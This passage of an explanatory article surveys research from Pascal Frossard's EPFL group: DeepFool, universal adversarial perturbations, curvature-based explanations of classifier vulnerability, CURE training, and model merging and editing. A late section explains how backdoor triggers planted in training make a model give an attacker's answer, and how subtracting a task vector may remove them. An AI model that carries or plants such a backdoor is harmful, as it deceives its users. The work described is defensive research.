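The MNIST tests ran on a laptop and the ImageNet tests on a graphics card, so running times are comparable only within a row of the table. On ImageNet, a perturbation with about a five-hundredth of the image's norm was enough to change GoogLeNet's classification.

The comparison with the fast gradient sign method exaggerates DeepFool's advantage. DeepFool fits the size of the change to each image, but the group ran the fast gradient sign method with one setting for all images, large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of them. Images that needed only a small change therefore received a far larger one. That method also limits the change to any single pixel, not the total length of the perturbation. When the group measured the largest single-pixel change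 instead, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were only about two to three times smaller.

The measurements did not fully agree with the group's earlier conclusion about flexibility. GoogLeNet was more accurate than CaffeNet but less robust, and on CIFAR-10 a network with an 11.5% error rate was less robust than one with a 22.6% error rate. Frossard's group noted in the slides that more complex networks are not necessarily more robust.

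DeepFool could also help to train networks. After up to five extra passes through training images perturbed by DeepFool, the two MNIST networks were about 50% more robust, and their error rates fell slightly. The same training with fast gradient sign images raised LeNet's error from 1% to 4.4%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too large, and found that doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations before training also reduced robustness. A large enough perturbation makes a handwritten 1 look like a 7, so training a network to label it a 1 teaches the wrong answer. They measured the gains with DeepFool itself, so the networks may not have become more robust to other methods.

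### How DeepFool has held up

Other researchers soon found smaller perturbations. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a more thorough search in 2017, and several groups later published other methods, most of which needed much more computation than DeepFool. In *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, one of DeepFool's inventors, examined what the algorithm gets wrong and helped to correct it.

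They found two faults in DeepFool. It stops as soon as the network's answer changes, often some way past the boundary. On CIFAR-10 images, most of its perturbations still worked after the researchers shortened them by almost a tenth. It also often approaches the boundary at a slant, although the shortest path meets it at a right angle. The cosine of the angle between DeepFool's path and the ideal direction, which should be 1, was 0.89 for the small LeNet but only 0.14 for the deeper ResNet-18.

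Their remedy, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the classifier's answer changes, then corrects the direction and repeats if necessary. On one CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the average perturbation from 0.17 to 0.11, with 32 gradient computations per image instead of 14. DeepFool had therefore overestimated that network's robustness by about half. Researchers now need a newer method for a precise figure, but DeepFool still gives a quick first estimate. CleverHans, a software library for testing classifiers, includes it. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists one restriction, that the user cannot choose which wrong answer the classifier gives.

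### One perturbation for most images

DeepFool computes a separate perturbation for every image, with full access to the network. The group next asked how much of that freedom is necessary. In the 2016 paper *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard studied perturbations restricted to m randomly chosen directions out of d. If the boundary is flat enough, the smallest such perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. With a hundredth of the directions, it is ten times as long, which on ImageNet can still be too small for a person to notice. On VGG-19, another ImageNet network, measurements made with DeepFool averaged within 4% of this prediction.

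In his talk, Frossard followed this result with the question of whether things could be worse, and answered it with universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that misleads a classifier on most images to which it is added. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), a CVPR paper written with Omar Fawzi and Frossard, required such a change v to meet two conditions:

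1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ
2. the probability that k(x + v) ≠ k(x), for a randomly chosen natural image x, is at least 1 − δ

The number ξ limits the size of the change, and δ is the share of images on which the change may fail. In the main experiment, no pixel value could change by more than 10, while the largest value in an image is typically about 250.

The four researchers took 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten for each class. Their algorithm goes through these images repeatedly, uses DeepFool to extend the common perturbation whenever an image keeps its label, and cuts the result back to the size limit. They then tested the perturbation on 50,000 other images and measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose assigned class changes. They also tested each perturbation, computed for one network, on the other five.

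| Network used to compute the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The fooling rates on the new images were almost the same as on the 10,000 used for the computation, so the perturbations did not depend on those particular pictures. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones. When perturbations computed for one network were applied to another, the rates were lower but still substantial. Between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have closely related designs, the rate was about 73%.

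A fooling rate counts every image whose label changes, even if the network had already misclassified it, so it is not an error rate. CaffeNet misclassifies 42.6% of ordinary ImageNet images, so some of the changed labels were already wrong. Random noise provides a better comparison. When the group limited the length of the change to 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image, the universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, while random noise of the same length fooled it on only 10%.

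This length is also roughly fifteen times that of the average DeepFool perturbation for CaffeNet, so a single change for all images must be much larger than one made for a particular image. The researchers described the universal perturbation as almost invisible and printed examples, including photographs from a mobile phone, but they did not test what viewers noticed. Fawzi said in an EPFL interview, *When deep learning mistakes a coffee maker for a cobra* (2017), that the group had calculated the smallest possible perturbation, but according to the paper, the algorithm searches only for one that is small enough.

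Each network also has more than one such perturbation. The group found five for GoogLeNet, nearly at right angles to one another, by going through the images in different orders. The perturbed images from many classes ended up with the same few wrong labels, which the researchers had not chosen in advance. They suspected that these labels occupy large regions of the image space, and traced the perturbations to similarities between distant parts of the decision boundary.

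In the interview, Moosavi-Dezfooli called the results alarming. He expected people with bad intentions could find similar tricks, and mentioned medical imaging as a field that needs guaranteed results. The group tried the most obvious defence, training on perturbed images. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, added one of them to about half of the training images and trained the network for five more passes. A new universal perturbation, computed for the retrained network, still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. When they repeated the procedure, the rate rose to 80.0%. On their conference poster, they reported 79% after a third round.

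## Explaining the weakness, later research and public role

A universal perturbation can be about ten times smaller than random noise that misleads a classifier equally often. In the paper that introduced these perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the reason in the shape of the decision boundary. The shortest path from an image to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the path's direction shows the boundary's orientation at that point. If the orientations near different images were unrelated, no single perturbation could do much better than noise.

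The group computed these shortest paths for many images on CaffeNet and scaled each to length 1. They applied a singular value decomposition, which ranks perpendicular directions by how much of a set of vectors each accounts for. The leading directions accounted for much more than they would have if the paths had pointed in random directions. The paths therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

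To test whether this subspace matters, the group drew a random vector from its first 100 directions, gave it a length of 2,000 and added it to images they had not used to find the subspace. This changed the network's labels for nearly 38% of the images, compared with 10% for ordinary random noise and 85% for the universal perturbation. Noise from the shared subspace is therefore much more likely to mislead the network than ordinary noise, but most directions in the subspace are far less effective than the one the algorithm finds. The group offered the subspace as a hypothesis and a partial explanation of the weakness.

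### Shared directions of curvature

They next worked on a theory with Stefano Soatto of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the paper for 2018, according to EPFL's *New paper on deep nets robustness analysis*. An earlier version, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), proved one theorem for flat boundaries and another for curved ones.

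The flat version assumes that the boundary is flat near each image and that every image lies at distance 1 from it. If all the shortest paths lie in a subspace of m dimensions, there is a vector v with

‖v‖ ≤ √(e · m) / δ

such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images. (Here e is about 2.718.) The theorem needs "or subtracting" because, with a two-class linear classifier, any one vector moves only one of the classes towards the boundary. The length grows with √m, whereas for random noise it grows with √d, where d is the number of dimensions of the whole image space.

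This bound is too loose to explain the measurements. For 100 dimensions and 85% of images, it allows a length of about 110, while the universal perturbation for CaffeNet was only about fifteen times as long as the average DeepFool perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors also concluded that the flat model does not fully explain how vulnerable deep networks are.

In the second model the boundary may bend around the image, so that a step sideways reaches it sooner than it would reach a flat boundary. Suppose that, near almost every image, the boundary bends this way with a curvature of at least κ along most directions of one m-dimensional subspace. Then some vector of length at most

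√(2 · ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images, where β is the share of directions in the subspace that fail the condition. The stronger the shared curvature, the shorter the vector. The proof draws the vector at random from the subspace, so it also provides a way to make universal perturbations.

The group tried this on LeNet, trained on CIFAR-10. They used 100 training images to find the directions in which the boundary curved most on average, and drew random vectors from them. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need to mislead the network on most images. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors drawn from the subspace of shortest paths did worse.

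Both theorems hold for any classifier that meets their conditions, but the group checked whether deep networks meet them only by measurement. Averaged over 1,000 test images, the boundary curved in the required way, whereas the theorem requires this near almost every image. The curvature account fits two earlier findings. The curved directions of two networks partly coincided, which would explain why a perturbation made for one network often works on another. And since the subspace contains many vectors that can fool a network, one retrained to resist some of them can still be fooled by others.

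In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the decision boundary near an image is flat along most directions and strongly curved along only a few. They also found that each class occupies a single connected region.

These results complicated the group's 2015 view that classifiers are vulnerable because they are not flexible enough. In *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, a 2017 review for *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard called the relation between a network's flexibility and its robustness an open problem. They also did not know which operations or learned weights make different parts of the boundary so similar, or whether the boundary is flat in most directions because of the training method or the design of the networks.

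### Training for low curvature

If curvature makes networks vulnerable, reducing it should make them more robust. The group tested this on the loss, the number that training aims to minimize, which is high when a network gives the correct class a low probability. For example, the loss for a single input number x could be x² or 2x − 1. At x = 1, both have the value 1 and the slope 2. If the network makes a mistake once the loss reaches 4, this happens at x = 2 with the curved loss and at x = 2.5 with the straight one. The straight loss therefore allows a 50% larger change in x before the network makes a mistake.

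Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first measured what adversarial training does to the loss. Such training, on perturbed images, was the most reliable defence known, and it greatly reduced the curvature. To find out whether this caused the robustness or merely accompanied it, they left out the perturbed training images and penalized curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds to the loss ℓ the penalty

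γ · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here ∇ℓ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each pixel value, and z is a direction of length 1 in which the loss rises quickly. The penalty measures how much the slopes change between the image and a point a short step h away, and γ sets its weight. In the example above, with a step of 1.5, the slope of x² rises from 2 to 5, so the penalty before weighting is 9. The straight loss has a constant slope, so its penalty is 0.

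They gave two networks already trained on CIFAR-10 another 20 passes through the data with this penalty. They then attacked the networks with PGD, which changes an image in repeated small steps to increase the loss. The attack used 20 steps and changed no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. The table gives the share of images classified correctly. The figures for adversarial training come from Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT, which had made that method standard.

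| Network and images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under attack | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, ordinary images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, under attack | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Under attack, networks trained with the penalty alone were more than four-fifths as accurate as adversarially trained ones, which is good evidence that lower curvature is a main cause of the robustness, though probably not the only one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that adversarial training also has effects their approximation misses, or that they had not found the best settings for CURE. The result also counts against Goodfellow's view that near-linearity causes the weakness, since a more nearly linear loss made networks more robust.

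Some defences only hide the slopes an attacker follows, without making the network harder to mislead. The researchers checked for this by attacking the WideResNet with 100 steps instead of 20, which lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%. They also used a method that doesn't rely on slopes, which left accuracy at 44.5%.

CURE became part of the doctoral thesis that Moosavi-Dezfooli defended on 11 November 2019. The abstract of Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, describes CURE's robustness as "on par with adversarial training", but the table shows gaps of 7.4 and 4.4 percentage points, and the 2018 paper calls the results slightly worse. CURE is faster because it needs two gradient computations per training step, compared with around ten for strong adversarial training, and it can start from an already trained network.

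### Real but fragile features

Mądry's group offered a different explanation, based on the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that images contain patterns that really help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. They call a feature f(x), such as a score for how furry an image looks, useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A useful feature is non-robust if small perturbations, chosen for each image, can make that average negative. Training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

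In their main experiment, they perturbed each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. The new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for random guessing.

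They had chosen those wrong labels at random, so some visible features might still have matched them. In a stricter version, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. Anything the network learned from the visible shapes would then lead it to wrong answers on ordinary pictures, yet it still scored 43.7% on them, so it must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

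Non-robust features could also explain why perturbations made for one network fool others, since different networks would learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that the types of network that learned most from the relabelled images were also misled most often by perturbations from the network used to make those images.

The experiments show that fragile features exist and that networks use them, but not that every adversarial perturbation relies on them. Ilyas and colleagues cited perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed, which mislead a network but are of no use for training a new one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of learned weights.

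The geometric account describes where the boundary lies and how it bends, and the feature-based account offers a reason why it lies there, so both can be right. Frossard's group combined the two in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020). Two of Frossard's doctoral students, Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez and Apostolos Modas, led the work. Moosavi-Dezfooli had by then moved to ETH Zurich. The team used DeepFool to measure the distance from an image to the boundary in selected directions only.

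In an artificial dataset with 100 dimensions, only one carried information about the class. The median distance to the network's boundary was 2.5 along that dimension and 12.4 when the perturbation could use only the other 99. The network's boundary ran mainly across the one useful direction.

For photographs, the researchers sorted the directions by frequency, from slow changes in brightness across the image to fine detail. In networks trained on ImageNet, the boundary was close to the images in low-frequency directions and far from them in high-frequency ones. When the researchers swapped low and high frequencies in all the images and trained again, this pattern largely reversed, which showed that the data, as well as the network's design, helped determine where the boundary lay.

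On CIFAR-10 the boundary was close at all frequencies, so the networks seemed to be using fine detail as well. When the researchers removed the high frequencies from the test images, an ordinary network classified only 27.45% of them correctly. A network trained on images without high frequencies became insensitive to them, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 points lower. A few more training passes through filtered images had the same effect on a network that had already learned to use fine detail. Its boundary stayed close in the high-frequency directions only as long as the training images contained high-frequency features.

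The boundary also responds sharply to small shifts in the training data. In another artificial dataset, a network could separate the classes by a simple gap in one direction or by an alternating pattern in another. When the parameter that sets the gap was below 0.2, the network barely used the gap, and above 0.5 it used nothing else. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argued that adversarial training exploits this sensitivity. Its perturbations lay mostly in the low frequencies, yet the boundary moved away from the data most in the high frequencies, as if the network had been trained without the fine detail.

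This supports the view that networks are vulnerable along features they find useful, but it does not show that all such features are fragile or invisible, because a band of frequencies only roughly approximates a feature. In the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) proposed using adversarial examples more widely to understand deep learning.

Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard returned to features in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), written with researchers at other institutions. Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of fast adversarial training in which a network learns to resist a simple one-step attack but suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. When the researchers added an artificial, easily learned feature to standard image sets, the failure appeared with smaller perturbations than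 usual. The result links the failure to features in the data, although an added pattern may not behave like the natural features of photographs.

### Editing, merging and securing large models

Modas completed his doctorate in 2022, Ortiz-Jiménez in 2023 and Javier Maroto in 2024, according to EPFL. Meanwhile, part of the laboratory had moved from studying changes in a model's input to studying changes in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining a large model for every correction costs too much, so the aim is to edit the weights to alter one ability. In this work, a model is robust if the rest of its behaviour stays the same after the edit.

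The starting point is task arithmetic, a technique from Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues. One trains a copy of a model further on a single task and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The difference, τ, is called a task vector. Adding several task vectors to the original weights merges the new skills into one model:

θ_new = θ_original + λ₁ · τ₁ + λ₂ · τ₂

The factors λ set the strength of each change. Ortiz-Jiménez, Frossard and Alessandro Favero, whose thesis Frossard co-directed, asked when this works. Their answer was a property they named weight disentanglement. The merged model must behave like the model with only τ₁ added on inputs from the first task, like the model with only τ₂ added on inputs from the second, and like the original model on all other inputs. For example, if τ₁ is the change for road signs and τ₂ the change for satellite photographs, adding τ₂ must not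 affect how the model classifies a stop sign.

Comparing the merged model's answers with those of the models that received only one task vector measures how far a model falls short. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), Favero's thesis, describes this test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The error was small only near the original weights. A linear approximation of the model had a larger region of small error but did worse on single tasks.

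Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) calls the work that introduced it "seminal" and looks for ways to build task vectors that interfere less. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) cites two further papers on merging by Frossard with Ke Wang, Nikolaos Dimitriadis and others. One of them describes LiNeS, which adjusts the size of the changes layer by layer so that a model forgets less of what it knew. The laboratory has also studied merging in classifiers with a fixed list of classes, in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025). Earlier work focused mainly on models like CLIP, which can take any class name as text.

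*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), also from Frossard's group, applies the idea to security. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. The researchers treat the backdoor as one more task with its own task vector. Subtracting that vector should remove the backdoor and leave the model's other abilities intact, provided the vector is disentangled from the rest. If it overlaps with an ordinary task, subtracting it would also harm the model's performance on that task.

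*MEMOIR* (2025), by Wang, Frossard and others in the group, presents a method for correcting facts in a language model one after another. Each correction should work for the original question and for rephrasings of it, and should leave unrelated answers alone. Repeated edits to the same weights tend to overwrite one another, so MEMOIR leaves the original weights untouched and adds a second matrix of the same size, initially all zeros, beside one layer. Each correction changes only some of this matrix's columns, and different corrections use different columns, which reduces overwriting. When a prompt arrives, the program activates the columns related to it and adds their output to that of the original layer. Wang and his co-authors report that the method balances the three aims better than earlier methods, even after many edits.

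Fawzi went to UCLA as a postdoctoral researcher after his doctorate, and by late 2018 he was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

### Offices and public positions

Frossard is academic co-director of the EPFL AI Center and of the Swiss Data Science Center, which EPFL runs jointly with ETH Zurich, according to EPFL's *Frossard, Pascal*. He also has a courtesy appointment in EPFL's school of computer and communication sciences. He teaches a course on machine learning for networks and a doctoral seminar in which students examine the strengths and weaknesses of scientific arguments.

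In his 2017 talk at Google, Frossard presented robustness mainly as a way to understand classifiers. The magazine review he wrote with Fawzi and Moosavi-Dezfooli later that year put more weight on safety. Their examples were medical imaging and self-driving cars, which must recognize signs and pedestrians even when these are partly hidden or tampered with. They warned that an attacker may need very little information about a model to construct a universal perturbation, and they asked for formal guarantees of robustness because it is "practically impossible to test against all possible attacks".

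The 2020 paper on features and boundaries ends with a statement on its possible effects. Its four researchers hoped their method would help make networks rely on the same features as human vision, which could make the networks' decisions easier to explain in fields such as medicine. They also acknowledged that attackers could use knowledge of those features to build more efficient attacks, and urged people who deploy networks in safety-critical systems to find and protect the places where the boundary lies dangerously close.
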